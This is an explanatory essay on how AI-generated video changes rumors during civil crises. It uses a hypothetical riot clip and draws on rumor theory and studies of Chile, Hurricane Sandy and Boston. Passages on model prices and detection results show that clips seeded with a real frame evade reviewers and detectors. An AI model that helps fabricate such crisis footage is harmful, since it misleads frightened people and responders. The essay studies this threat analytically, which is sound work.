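# How generated video changes rumors during fast-moving civil crises

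## Rumors, civil crises and generated video

A rumor is an unverified report, true or false, that people pass on to make sense of an uncertain situation. Rumors are common in civil crises (sudden events affecting public safety, such as riots, shootings, disasters and attacks), when events move faster than information can be confirmed. Since 2025, anyone spreading a rumor has been able to add realistic video to it, because AI models can make footage with sound from a written description or a photograph.

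In a hypothetical case, a crowd gathers outside a police station in a port city at 9:10 on a Friday evening, after a man has died in custody there. The police have published only one sentence, asking people to avoid the area. A resident posts a photograph of a police van beside a pharmacy on the corner. Someone gives the photograph to a video model, and at 9:40 a clip appears in which the van accelerates into the crowd and people scream. The first frame is the genuine photograph, and the model generated everything after it. Thousands of people watch the clip before ten o'clock, including parents whose children are in that street. The police press office does not yet know that the clip was generated, or whether a van has hit anyone.

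### Rumor, misinformation and disinformation

The rumor in the port city is that a police van drove into the crowd. The clip is only evidence for this claim, which can be true even if the clip is false.

Researchers have long defined a rumor as an unverified claim that may be true or false. The psychologist Robert Knapp, who analyzed more than a thousand rumors from the Second World War, described a rumor in 1944 as a topical proposition for belief that spreads without official verification. In *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird (2023) compare rumor with two newer terms, misinformation and disinformation. Misinformation is false content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone plants or spreads to deceive.

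One clip can fall under all of these terms on the same evening. Whoever made the van clip and posted it as real was spreading disinformation. If no van hit anyone, a worried father who forwards the clip in good faith is spreading misinformation. Both are also spreading a rumor while the report is unverified. To use either of the newer terms, a person must know that the content is false or misleading, and to use "disinformation" they must also know what the sender intended. At 9:40, nobody except the clip's maker knows whether it is false or misleading, or why it was posted.

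Spiro and Starbird, who study online rumors at the University of Washington, prefer the older word "rumor". Their group started with that term, switched to "misinformation" after 2016, and returned to "rumor" in 2022 while monitoring claims about US elections, because they had found the newer terms cumbersome and sometimes inaccurate. They still use "disinformation" for campaigns that are plainly manipulative. In their view, calling a report a rumor lets responders (the emergency services, police, public agencies and officials who manage a crisis and inform the public) act on it before anyone has established its truth or motive.

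An unverified report can be true because people at the scene may know what happened before any official does. Some institutions also have reasons to keep quiet. Spiro and Starbird give the examples of an energy company that withholds information about pollution and an agency that hides its own incompetence. Other rumors combine an accurate observation with a wrong explanation. In 1954, drivers in Bellingham, Washington, found pits in their windshields, and within a week people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding them too. The most frightening proposed cause was fallout from hydrogen bomb tests, but the pits were existing damage that car owners had previously overlooked.

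Anyone who tries to stop a rumor therefore risks denying something true. Suppose that a van in the port city did injure a woman, one street away, where nobody was filming. If the police answer the clip with "This is fake, nothing happened", they are right that the clip is fake, but a woman was still hurt. Once the hospital confirms her injuries, people will find the next police statement harder to believe. Spiro and Starbird warn of this risk, citing the theory that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak as a potentially valid claim that was mislabeled. A true rumor may also contain a warning that people need. But leaving rumors unanswered can also harm people, as when amateur sleuths online identified innocent people as suspects after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. It is safer to address the clip and the event separately, by saying that the video is not genuine and that the police are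 still checking whether anyone has been hurt.

### Four kinds of misleading footage

Generated video joins older ways of misleading people with pictures. The same riot can supply an example of each.

Miscaptioned footage is genuine footage that someone presents as showing another place, time or event. In the port city, a user finds a three-year-old recording of a van driving through a crowd abroad and posts it with tonight's date and the name of a local street.

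Conventional editing uses ordinary software to cut, splice or retouch a recording. A resident films the van braking several meters short of the crowd, and people stumble and fall as they back away. Another user cuts the two seconds of braking. In the edited clip, the van rushes forward and appears to knock people to the ground.

AI-altered footage also begins with a genuine recording, but an AI tool has sharpened, completed or animated it and so added details the camera did not capture. For example, someone asks a tool to clarify a dark, blurred clip of the van's side window, and the tool draws a rifle where the recording shows only a smear. The person who posts the result may sincerely believe the rifle was there, so this kind of footage is hard to judge by motive. Such changes can also be hard to see. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) tests systems that detect video misinformation.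 Researchers swapped faces in real videos, changed or inserted objects, and confirmed that two leading AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, could not identify the manipulation from the video alone. Because the researchers chose examples that defeat those models, the result shows that such alterations exist but not how often they succeed.

Generated video is footage that an AI model makes from a text prompt, a still image or both. The clip of the van accelerating is one example, and a clip of a burning hospital that a user made from one typed sentence alone would be another.

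The border between the last two kinds is blurred. A model that animates a genuine photograph keeps one real frame and generates all the movement. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* describes a feature that continues an existing video from its end, using up to ten seconds of the earlier footage as a guide. Someone could use it to extend a genuine ten-second recording of a tense crowd by ten seconds in which the crowd attacks. Anyone checking the clip needs to know which seconds a camera recorded. Finding the original photograph or recording does not settle this, and may make the invented part more believable because the street and the van really were there.

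Miscaptioning, an older method, remains the most common, at least among posts that users have challenged. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers about 86,000 video posts from X on which someone had written a Community Note. Users write these notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Of the videos, 75.6% were miscaptioned, 12.8% were AI-generated and 9.3% were edited. The researchers sorted them using keywords and an AI model, with no separate category for AI-altered footage. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 87% of the labels for AI-generated video.

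### What video models can produce

A text-to-video model turns a written description into a clip. Developers add random noise to large numbers of videos and train the model to remove it. To make a new clip, the model starts from noise alone and removes it in steps, using the description to guide each step. An image-to-video model works similarly but also uses a picture, often as the opening frame. The continuation looks plausible, but the model has no information about what happened after the picture was taken.

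*MAGI-2 Preview*, a model from Sand.ai that anyone can download, works in both modes. It generates a ten-second clip at low resolution, and a second model then raises the clip to full high definition (1080p). The sound is generated together with the picture.

Current video models can generate clips longer than ten seconds. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 makes 30 seconds of video and sound in a single pass, and users can extend the result to several minutes, according to the company's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Kling 4.0, released in October 2026, also reaches 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0* (2026). Google's current model is limited to 15 seconds, as Nangia announced in November in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Any of these lengths would be enough for the van video.

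Generated speech has improved along with clip length. Kling 4.0 matches a speaker's lips to dialogue in several languages. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google's model is meant to produce more natural speech than its predecessor. A user can therefore generate a frightened bystander or a uniformed officer talking to the camera, as well as a view of the street.

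Prices vary widely, even among models of similar quality. The independent tester Artificial Analysis asks people to compare clips that different models have made from the same picture. In *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, its ranking of models that also produce sound, the seven leaders score too closely to put in a firm order, yet their list prices run from $2.55 to $34.12 for a minute of video. At those rates ten seconds cost between 43 cents and $5.69. Newer releases are near the bottom of that range:

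- Google charges $0.07 a second at medium resolution (720p), according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布*, and offers free 15-second clips through its Vids service.
- Sand.ai's full MAGI-2 makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound for 0.5 yuan a second, as 魏 and 鲁 (2026), in *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2视频生成模型*, reported on November 25. A clip of the maximum length costs 15 yuan, or roughly two US dollars.
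- Vidu Q4 Preview starts at 0.09 yuan a second, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an October article on the price war among Chinese developers.

A bystander can now afford to make a clip during a riot. Video generators have also moved closer to their audience. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* records that Grok Imagine 1.0, an earlier version of xAI's generator, was available on X's website, so a user could make a clip with dialogue on the same site where it would circulate.

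A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI's *Sora 2* page states that the company shut down that model, once its flagship for video, on September 24, 2026. *MAGI-2 Preview* needs eight data-center processors, so a home computer can't run it, but an organization that rents servers could. 魏 and 鲁 report that Sand.ai intends to release the full MAGI-2 for download as soon as it can.

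In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well people recognize generated crisis video, in a setup close to the port city case. They took 1,830 clips of real events, including wars, disasters and public emergencies, and gave the first frame of each to nine image-to-video models with a text prompt. Twenty reviewers then watched real and generated clips in mixed order, without knowing where each came from. They recognized generated clips in 60.3% of judgments, but in only 40.7% for Seedance 2.0, the hardest model to recognize, which ByteDance has since replaced with a newer one. They also mistook real footage for generated video in 22.8% of judgments. The reviewers knew that some clips were artificial and were looking for them. A parent looking at a phone at 9:45 has no such warning, so the test probably overstates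 how well ordinary viewers would do.

Starting a generated video from a real frame also makes it harder for some automatic detectors to catch. Liang and colleagues used one model to generate the same scenes with and without real pictures, then tested existing detectors on the clips. Detectors made by giving general AI models extra training for this task caught an average of 70.5% of the clips made from text alone, 42.7% of those that began with a real frame, and 28.3% of those that began and ended with one. Seven detectors of an older design showed no such steady decline, but on average they did no better than chance in any of the three conditions.

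### Volume, persistence and correction

Whether generated video makes rumors worse depends on what one measures. Three measures are useful, and each has parts that can move separately.

Volume is how many distinct rumors circulate, how many posts carry them and how many people see them. Adding these three counts together would be meaningless. Persistence is how long a rumor circulates and how long it affects people's judgment after someone has refuted it. Correction is information that a clip or claim is false. Its quality depends on how fast it arrives, how many people who saw the rumor also see the correction, and how much it changes their beliefs.

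Suppose the port city has two nights of rioting, with invented numbers for each. On Thursday, before anyone posts a generated clip, 30 different rumors circulate in 3,000 posts with 900,000 total views. On Friday, the van clip draws attention away from most other stories, and 12 rumors circulate in 2,000 posts with four million total views. An analyst who counts rumors will report that Friday was quieter, while one who counts views will report that the problem more than quadrupled.

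Similarly, a clip can keep affecting people's opinions after a quick correction and after they stop sharing it. The resident who took the photograph recognizes it and says so at 10:15, only 35 minutes after the clip appeared, but most of the night's viewers have already moved on and never see the correction. By Saturday noon hardly anyone is sharing the clip. A week later, some residents who accept that the video was artificial still think of the police as people who drive into crowds.

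Real data from X show a similar split, with AI-generated videos challenged later than miscaptioned ones but more often successfully. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median wait for a first Community Note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. Yet raters agreed on at least one note for 36.2% of the AI-generated videos, compared with 29.5% of the miscaptioned ones, and needed fewer notes to reach agreement. Needing fewer notes does not necessarily mean taking less time, so the figures do not establish that viewers saw a correction sooner. The data also cover posts on every subject, with an unknown share about crises, and exclude false videos that never received a note.

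## Why rumors arise

People in the port city would have passed on reports about the police even if nobody had made a clip. A man had died, a crowd had gathered, and the police had published one sentence. Researchers still use two explanations from the mid-twentieth century for why rumors grow in such conditions, and the two lead to different expectations about generated video.

### Importance times ambiguity

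The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied rumors in the United States during the Second World War. They condensed their explanation into a formula, which they called the basic law of rumor:

R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. The sign ~ means "varies with". In Issues in Science and Technology, Spiro and Starbird date the law to 1946, and their own framework for judging rumors still uses both importance and ambiguity. The formula describes the conditions for rumor at a given moment. Separate mathematical models of spread bear on how long a rumor lasts.

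Allport and Postman multiplied importance by ambiguity because they thought a rumor needs both. A mother whose son is sitting beside her at home cares enormously whether he is in the crowd, but she knows he isn't, so she has no use for rumors about it. Few people in the port city know who will win a council election on another continent, but nobody there cares. In each case one term is zero, so the product is zero, whereas a sum would still predict some rumor. Donovan (2007) reads the formula the same way in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, a critical history of rumor research.

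Multiplying the terms also means that a change in one matters more when the other is large. If importance is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, cutting ambiguity by 0.5 lowers R by 0.45. If importance is 0.1, the same cut lowers R by only 0.05. On this view, a clear police statement reduces rumor most among the people with the most at stake.

Ambiguity can arise even when there is plenty of news. Allport and Postman gave three sources of ambiguity in a 1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960): people receive no authentic news, they receive conflicting reports of equal credibility, or they distrust the officials and censors who supply the news. Their 1947 book also mentioned people who are unwilling to accept the facts, according to *World War II ‘Rumor Clinics’ Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*, an article on the newspaper columns that debunked wartime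 rumors. At 9:30 the port city has almost no news. An hour later it has a clip and a resident who says the clip is false, so the ambiguity now comes from conflicting reports.

Allport and Postman had some evidence that a trusted statement reduces belief in rumors. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Americans told one another that the fleet had been wiped out and that Washington was hiding the losses. On February 20, 1942, the two psychologists surveyed about 200 college students, and 68% said the losses exceeded the official figures. President Roosevelt denied the rumors in a broadcast three days later. When the psychologists questioned a similar group on February 25, about two-thirds of the students who had missed the speech believed the rumors, compared with roughly 44% of those who had heard or read it. Students who sought out the speech may already have trusted Roosevelt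 more, so the speech may not explain the whole difference. The survey also measured belief, while R refers to circulation.

The same paper gives emotion a larger role than the formula does. Allport and Postman thought that rumors circulate because they explain and relieve emotional tension. A rumor that the fleet is gone gives frightened people a reason for their fear, and a rumor that some group is shirking gives angry people someone to blame. Of 1,000 rumors collected in 1942, 66% expressed hostility toward a group, 25% fear and 2% a wish. The van rumor would give people both a reason for fear and someone to blame even without a video.

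### What retelling does to a story

Allport and Postman also wanted to know how a rumor's content changes as it travels. They projected a picture onto a screen, and someone described about twenty of its details to a volunteer who could not see it. That volunteer repeated the description to a second, and so on through six or seven people. The psychologists ran the procedure with more than forty groups, including students, soldiers, hospital patients and police officials, and found three kinds of change.

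Leveling is the loss of detail. In the eleven experiments with a plotted curve, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, most of them early on. The remaining account was short enough to repeat almost by rote, so the last versions hardly changed.

Sharpening is the emphasis retellers give to the details that survive. They often kept odd words, large objects and anything that moved. Some described a subway train as moving when the picture showed it standing at a station. Retellers also added explanations. One volunteer who received a garbled account of the subway scene inferred that there had been an accident, and later volunteers accepted and sharpened this idea.

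Assimilation is the reshaping of details to fit what people expect, want or already believe. In Allport and Postman's experiments, a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives was reported as carrying medical supplies. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, and in more than half of the experiments that used it, the final report put the razor in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman could not say whether this reflected hatred, because a familiar stereotype could lead people without hostile feelings to make the same error.

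A video file does not lose details in this way, so the hundredth person to receive the van clip sees the same van and screaming crowd as the first. Captions and conversations about the clip can still become shorter and more slanted. A generated video can also begin with a distortion that once took several retellings to develop. Allport and Postman's volunteers turned a standing train into a moving one as they retold the scene, while the maker of the van clip used generation to make a photographed van move.

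### News that people make for themselves

The volunteers in these experiments had to pass on one account without asking questions. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani thought people in a real crisis do something quite different. *Improvised news* (Shibutani, 1966) examined how people in crises reach a working understanding of what is happening. Its cases included the spread of rumors in the wartime camps where the US government interned Japanese Americans.

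Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor* attributes rumors to a shortage of news. When people want more news than the usual authoritative sources supply, they turn to one another. Censorship, damaged communications and distrust of officials can all cause the shortage. People then pool what they have seen, interpret it using their assumptions, challenge details that do not fit, and settle on the account that seems most plausible. Shibutani sees a rumor as this joint attempt to explain an event, and its errors need not come from bad memory or deceit.

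A rumor can be badly wrong even when each step in the reasoning behind it seems reasonable to people who share the same assumptions. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance. When the Belgian army used guerrilla tactics, the soldiers drew on what they knew of the irregular French fighters of 1870 and concluded that priests were inciting civilians to murder and that church towers held machine guns.

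According to Shibutani, groups reason less carefully as they become more excited. When excitement is mild, people rely on established contacts, judge reports critically and usually end up fairly close to the truth. In a catastrophe or a mob, they also exchange news with strangers, judge it less critically and accept whatever suits the prevailing fear or anger. Bored people may pass on rumors for entertainment without believing them. During a riot on a Friday evening, people in all of these states may be watching the same clip, including those at the station, worried relatives and distant spectators.

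Shibutani doubted that propagandists could easily plant a rumor, because the people who hear it alter it until it seems plausible to them. Propagandists had apparently done better by exploiting a rumor that was already circulating, or by staging an event that made one believable. Generating a video is similar to staging an event, but takes only a few seconds of computing.

### Anxiety, belief and threat

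Allport and Postman's formula has no term for fear, although fear appears throughout their wartime examples. They adapted the formula from Douglas McGregor's 1938 research on how people make predictions, rather than deriving it from measurements of rumor. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow later proposed a revision with four factors that lead people to spread rumors: personal anxiety, general uncertainty, belief that the rumor is credible (which Rosnow called credulity), and a personal stake in the outcome. Severe anxiety also makes people less careful about whether what they pass on is plausible.

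Researchers can separate anxiety from importance, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, gave a rumor to groups of eight people who had scored high or low on an anxiety test. The groups rated the issues as about equally important. Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, made students anxious by having them watch a classmate fail an oral exam they were about to take. These students repeated rumors more eagerly than students who had reviewed easy questions. The experiment had only 24 participants, and facing an exam is very different from being caught in a riot.

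Pezzo and Beckstead's *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission* summarizes earlier research, which found that people generally spread a rumor more when they were anxious about the rumor itself. Anxiety about the situation and belief in the rumor had less consistent effects. Pezzo and Beckstead note that there were few studies, and that these often covered situations that caused only moderate anxiety.

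The psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia combined these findings with Shibutani's idea of collective explanation. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (2007), they argue that rumors help people make sense of ambiguity and manage threats. In the week after the destruction of Hiroshima, for example, survivors discussed several explanations, including a mist of gasoline and, correctly, energy from splitting small particles. People who hear a rumor that a dam is about to burst can respond by leaving. When people can do nothing about an event, a rumor may still make it easier to bear by explaining it. When the threat is to a group's good opinion of itself, its members can defend that opinion with a rumor that shames another group.

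DiFonzo and Bordia also sorted the statements in archived online discussions of rumors by what each one did, such as asking a question, giving information or expressing disbelief. The largest category, at 29%, was attempts to make sense of the problem. People introduced a rumor, offered information and weighed it, and then either reached an answer or lost interest. This is much closer to Shibutani's description than to a chain of people repeating a message.

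People do not have to believe a rumor to act on it. DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors* gives the example of a 1934 earthquake in India, after which people acted on disaster rumors they disbelieved. A father who suspects that the van clip is artificial may still drive to the police station to collect his daughter, and call other parents on the way.

### How the law has fared

Field studies support the claim that people spread rumors more when the issue is important to them. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumor in a girls' school after the principal had abruptly removed four students from class. Among pupils who shared the same uncertainty, those for whom the issue was important passed on the planted rumor far more and invented many more of their own. Shibutani's entry reports a similar pattern in a housing project, where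 residents were saying that the organizer of a planned nursery school was a communist. Of residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard the rumor, compared with 28% of the others. Parents of small children may also have known one another better, which could explain the difference too.

Some evidence also supports ambiguity as a cause. UC Irvine describes a study of Twitter posts during a campus lockdown, in which new rumors and retweets peaked during a 90-minute gap in messages from university staff. This pattern fits both theories well, but silence during an emergency raises fear as well as uncertainty, so the timing alone cannot separate their effects.

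A survey of 1,042 households in Memphis tested Shibutani more directly. Iben Browning had predicted an imminent and massive earthquake, and researchers asked residents where they were getting information. According to *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001), residents who used official sources more also used informal ones more, rather than replacing one with the other. Shibutani had expected this because he thought people who badly want news look for it everywhere. However, many respondents used neither, so a public threat does not lead everyone to look for an explanation.

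These observations don't establish that the terms multiply. They would also fit a rule in which rumor depends only on the smaller term, since that too gives zero whenever either term is zero. Shibutani wrote in the 1960s that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship, though the formula did identify the important variables. It is safest to take the law to mean only that rumor increases with each term and that neither condition is enough alone.

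Ambiguity is harder to measure than it looks. Donovan argues that the people discussing a rumor often create ambiguity themselves. During the racial conflicts of the late 1960s, callers to a rumor clinic in Detroit mostly reported general fears, even though there were plenty of real incidents they could have distorted. Rosnow and Gary Alan Fine observed in 1976 that a free press can add to confusion because its reports contradict one another. An analyst who scores ambiguity by counting official statements would miss both effects. Starbird et al. (2016) instead identified phrases that express uncertainty in crisis posts on Twitter, but a confident post may hide doubt, and most people who see a rumor write nothing.

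Allport and Postman conceded that the volunteers in their retelling experiments could not ask questions, passed the story on almost immediately, and had no personal stake in it. They expected most of these differences to make the laboratory accounts more accurate than real rumors. But several field studies found that rumors could spread accurately. Schachter and Burdick saw no distortion of the rumor they planted. The sociologist Theodore Caplow found that many rumors among American soldiers in the South Pacific became more accurate as they spread, because soldiers checked them and stopped listening to unreliable colleagues. DiFonzo's entry also reports a laboratory study in which retelling chains were more accurate when they included discussion.

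Shibutani's model of rumor as joint problem-solving also has exceptions. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died three years earlier and been replaced by a lookalike. Donovan cites research that found believers and skeptics sharply divided, with little engagement or joint problem-solving between them. In Donovan's own study of crime legends in internet newsgroups, debunkers did engage with believers, but pointing out a story's weaknesses helped believers produce a version that was harder to debunk. Someone who publicly explains why a van's shadow looks wrong in a generated video may likewise help the next person make a better one.

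### Which variable a video changes

Generated video can affect every term in these theories, though not always in the same direction. The following scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are illustrative and do not come from a study.

For example, a parent whose child is near the police station wants to know whether a van hit anyone. The importance of this question is 0.9 throughout. Before the clip appears, ambiguity is 0.8 and the parent's anxiety is 0.4. If the parent believes the clip, ambiguity falls to 0.2 and anxiety rises to 0.8. If the parent has seen both the clip and people calling it fake, ambiguity rises to 0.9 and anxiety to 0.7. The fifth column below applies Allport and Postman's formula. The last column replaces ambiguity in that formula with the average of ambiguity and anxiety. This is a simple way to include fear, but Rosnow did not propose it.

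| Parent's situation | Importance | Ambiguity | Anxiety | Importance × ambiguity | With anxiety included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clip yet | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Believes the clip | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Sees the clip disputed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Under the original law, a believed clip reduces rumor by three-quarters and a disputed clip increases it slightly. When anxiety is included, the believed clip reduces rumor by only a sixth and the disputed clip increases it by a third. The result for believers depends on the weight given to anxiety. If anxiety has a weight of 0.6 and ambiguity 0.4, a believed clip has no effect on rumor, and at any higher weight for anxiety it increases rumor.

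The total also depends on how many people believe the clip. If everyone else sees it as disputed, the original formula puts the average below its starting level whenever more than one viewer in seven believes the clip. The average is 0.37 with seven believers in ten and 0.75 with one in ten. A convincing clip could therefore reduce discussion at 9:45 but increase it at 10:30, when word has spread that something is wrong with the clip. A parent who becomes certain that the clip is false returns to roughly 0.72, because nobody has yet explained what happened outside the station.

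Some effects do not appear in the table. A viewer in another country might give the unrest an importance of 0.1 before the clip and 0.5 after it. If that viewer sees the clip disputed, the product rises from 0.08 to 0.45, a much larger increase than the parent's. Belief also raises new questions, because someone who is sure that the van hit the crowd will want to know how many people died, who gave the order and whether more vans are coming. Ambiguity has then risen for three new subjects, so the number of distinct rumors can grow while the original one is settled.

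The score of 0.18 for believers also shows a weakness in applying the law to video. According to DiFonzo's entry, people pass on rumors they believe more readily than ones they don't, and a parent who is certain about the van has an urgent reason to warn others. The clip is still unverified, so by definition the parent is spreading a rumor. Allport and Postman defined a as the ambiguity of the evidence. When a rumor is only words, how certain people feel usually matches how clear the evidence is, but a realistic generated video can make poor evidence feel conclusive.

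### What each theory predicts

Neither Allport and Postman nor Shibutani considered generated video, so the predictions here are inferences from their accounts.

On Allport and Postman's account, a generated clip that nearly everyone believes should reduce speculation about what happened, and a disputed one should increase it. Any clip that makes a remote event matter to more people should also increase rumor among them. How realistic the footage looks therefore matters, because it affects how many viewers believe it and for how long.

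Shibutani's account puts more weight on the shortage of news. If people lack information they trust, they will produce rumors with or without a video, and a clip will mainly affect which explanation they accept. If the police are informative and trusted, even a very realistic clip should attract little serious discussion. The theories do agree that a clip a group accepts as news would satisfy some of its demand for news and so reduce speculation.

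They also differ on how the content would change. Allport and Postman would expect people's descriptions of the clip to become shorter and closer to their prejudices, even though the file stays the same. Shibutani would expect people to add to the story, perhaps by naming the driver or suggesting a motive for the attack. In calmer groups, he would also expect somebody to find the original photograph. The clip's maker would have little control over how people interpreted it.

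The theories also predict different results if people are told only that the clip is fake. If people trust the source, this settles the dispute, and Allport and Postman's formula implies that rumor should fall from the level it had during the dispute. Shibutani's theory implies that people would still want news just as much, so they should soon turn to another account of the same event. Also telling them what had happened outside the station should reduce rumor under either theory.

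Rosnow's revision, together with DiFonzo and Bordia's work, implies that people who believe a clip should share it more because they are frightened and convinced, even though they feel little uncertainty. This conflicts with the original law. Testing it requires knowing what people thought of a clip when they shared it, which view counts do not record. To test Allport and Postman's account against Shibutani's, a researcher could compare crises that had equally little official news, only some of which produced a convincing clip. If the crises with a clip generated more rumors, Shibutani's emphasis on the shortage of news would look incomplete. His emphasis would look right if they generated about as many rumors but one explanation displaced the others.

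## What crisis studies found about online rumors

To judge how generated video changes rumors, we need to know what rumors were like before it existed. Most of that evidence comes from crisis informatics, the study of how people use digital media in emergencies. Its researchers have studied how people search for information, check on relatives, post eyewitness accounts and offer help. The best-known studies of rumor cover events between 2010 and 2014 and use posts from Twitter (now X), where researchers could collect millions of public posts.

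During the 2011 floods in Queensland, Australia, Twitter users were already sharing images and videos more than any other kind of content, including official emergency information, according to The Conversation's *How many fake Sandy pictures were really shared on social media*. The fair comparison for a generated clip is therefore a rumor with a photograph attached.

### Doubt after the Chile earthquake

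On February 27, 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of Chile, and a tsunami followed within minutes. Nearly 560 people died. Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo published a first analysis of the Twitter response that July, in *Twitter under crisis*. Their later paper, *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, describes a collection of 4.7 million tweets from the first four days. The researchers picked seven reports that reliable sources later confirmed and seven that proved false. For each report, they sorted between 42 and 700 different tweets by whether the writer affirmed, denied or questioned it.

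Users doubted the false rumors far more often than the true reports. They denied the false rumors in 53.8% of the tweets about them, questioned them in 13.9% and affirmed them in 32.3%. In tweets about the true reports, users denied them in 0.3%, questioned them in 2.6% and affirmed them in 97.1%. The researchers concluded that users' doubt might help software recognize false rumors.

However, 605 of the 836 denials were about one rumor, a false tsunami warning for the city of Valparaíso. Without it, only 26% of the tweets about false rumors denied them, while 52% affirmed them and 22% asked questions. Users still doubted the false rumors far more than the true reports.

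Users also expressed little doubt when it would have been useful. A false rumor of looting in parts of Santiago drew 218 affirmations, 20 questions and only two denials. A true report that people had looted a supermarket in Concepción drew 149 affirmations, two questions and no denials. A reader who relied on these reactions would have had little reason to believe one and reject the other. However, users correctly reported a tsunami in the towns of Iloca and Duao while the authorities were still ignoring it.

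Castillo and colleagues later trained software to separate news topics that people judged almost certainly true from more doubtful ones, using features such as question marks, links and the way a topic spread. One version matched these judgments on 61.8% of 288 topics, compared with 52.8% for always choosing the larger category. The judgments reflected what seemed credible to readers, which may differ from what was true.

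### Fake photographs during Hurricane Sandy

Soon after Hurricane Sandy hit the eastern United States in late October 2012, pictures appeared of sharks swimming through New Jersey streets and of a monstrous storm over the New York skyline. In *Faking Sandy*, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues searched about 1.8 million tweets for eight fake images, identified mainly from a list in the Guardian and other press coverage. They found 10,350 tweets containing one of the fakes and 5,767 containing genuine images. The Guardian's list covered the most widely shared pictures, so these totals can't show how common fakes were among all photographs of the storm.

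Very few people introduced the fake pictures. About 86% of the tweets were retweets, and 30 accounts, or 0.3% of the users, were responsible for 90% of those retweets. The pictures had been on Twitter for almost twelve hours before sharing rose sharply within a single hour on October 29. A correction in the first half-day would have reached people before most of the sharing, but it would have required someone to know by then which eight pictures were fake.

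Gupta and colleagues also compared the retweets with the network of who followed whom. Only 11% of the links between a retweeter and the account retweeted matched a follower relationship. They inferred that people in a crisis pass on what they find through searches and trending topics, whether or not they know the source. Their inference may overstate the role of strangers, because someone who saw the shark through a friend's retweet could appear in the data as retweeting the original account instead of the friend.

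Gupta and colleagues then trained software to distinguish tweets with fake images from tweets with genuine ones. It was right 97% of the time using features of the tweet, such as its length and punctuation, but little better than chance using features of the person who posted it. They acknowledge that many of the tweets were copies of one another, which may explain the high score. The software never examined the pictures, so it might well have missed a new fake with a different caption.

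### False reports and corrections in Boston

On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) used the attack to test the hopeful interpretation of the Chile results, that online crowds correct their own mistakes. They collected about 10.6 million tweets over six days, with some gaps when the volume was too high or the collection failed, and hand-coded the tweets about three false rumors.

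The largest rumor began with a true NBC News report that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user wrote that the child was a girl who had been running in the marathon, and within minutes another user deliberately added a photograph of a girl in a race. That post received only 33 retweets in the collection, but other people repeated the story in their own words, and it eventually appeared in more than 90,000 tweets.

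Another rumor was about two men with heavy backpacks and matching clothes seen in photographs of the scene. Users identified them first as Navy SEALs, then as employees of a private security company, and concluded that the US government had staged or carried out the attack.

The third rumor accused Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month. On April 18 the FBI published blurred pictures of two suspects, and that evening a former classmate said that Tripathi resembled one of them. For hours the accusation spread at one to three tweets a minute. Before 3 a.m., users claimed that the police had named Tripathi and another man as the suspects. The number of false tweets in ten minutes jumped from 40 to 4,690, and some news organizations repeated the claim. Neither man was a suspect, and Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing.

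The table compares the Boston counts with those from Chile. The ratio is the number of posts supporting a rumor for each post denying it.

| Rumor | Supporting | Denying | Ratio | Retweets counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, all seven false rumors | 502 | 836 | 0.6 to 1 | No |
| Chile, without the Valparaíso warning | 457 | 231 | 2 to 1 | No |
| Boston, girl killed while running | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 | Yes |
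| Boston, government involvement | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 | Yes |
| Boston, Tripathi as a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 | Yes |

Starbird and colleagues contrast their Boston ratios with the roughly equal numbers in Chile, but the Chile team counted a post and all its identical retweets as one item, while Starbird's team counted every retweet. The 93,353 tweets the Boston team examined for the story about the girl included only 3,275 different texts. Part of the gap could therefore come from people retweeting the false story more often than the corrections, even if the number of people writing each was less unequal. The Boston method is better for measuring how many posts carry a rumor, and for comparing these rumors with a generated clip that people share thousands of times unchanged.

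The three rumors also ended differently. Corrections of the story about the girl peaked within about an hour of the false posts but faded sooner, so the story kept circulating at a low level with little opposition. The claim of government involvement became more popular again at the end of the six days, after the police had found the bombers. Its critics mostly talked to each other rather than to the people who believed it.

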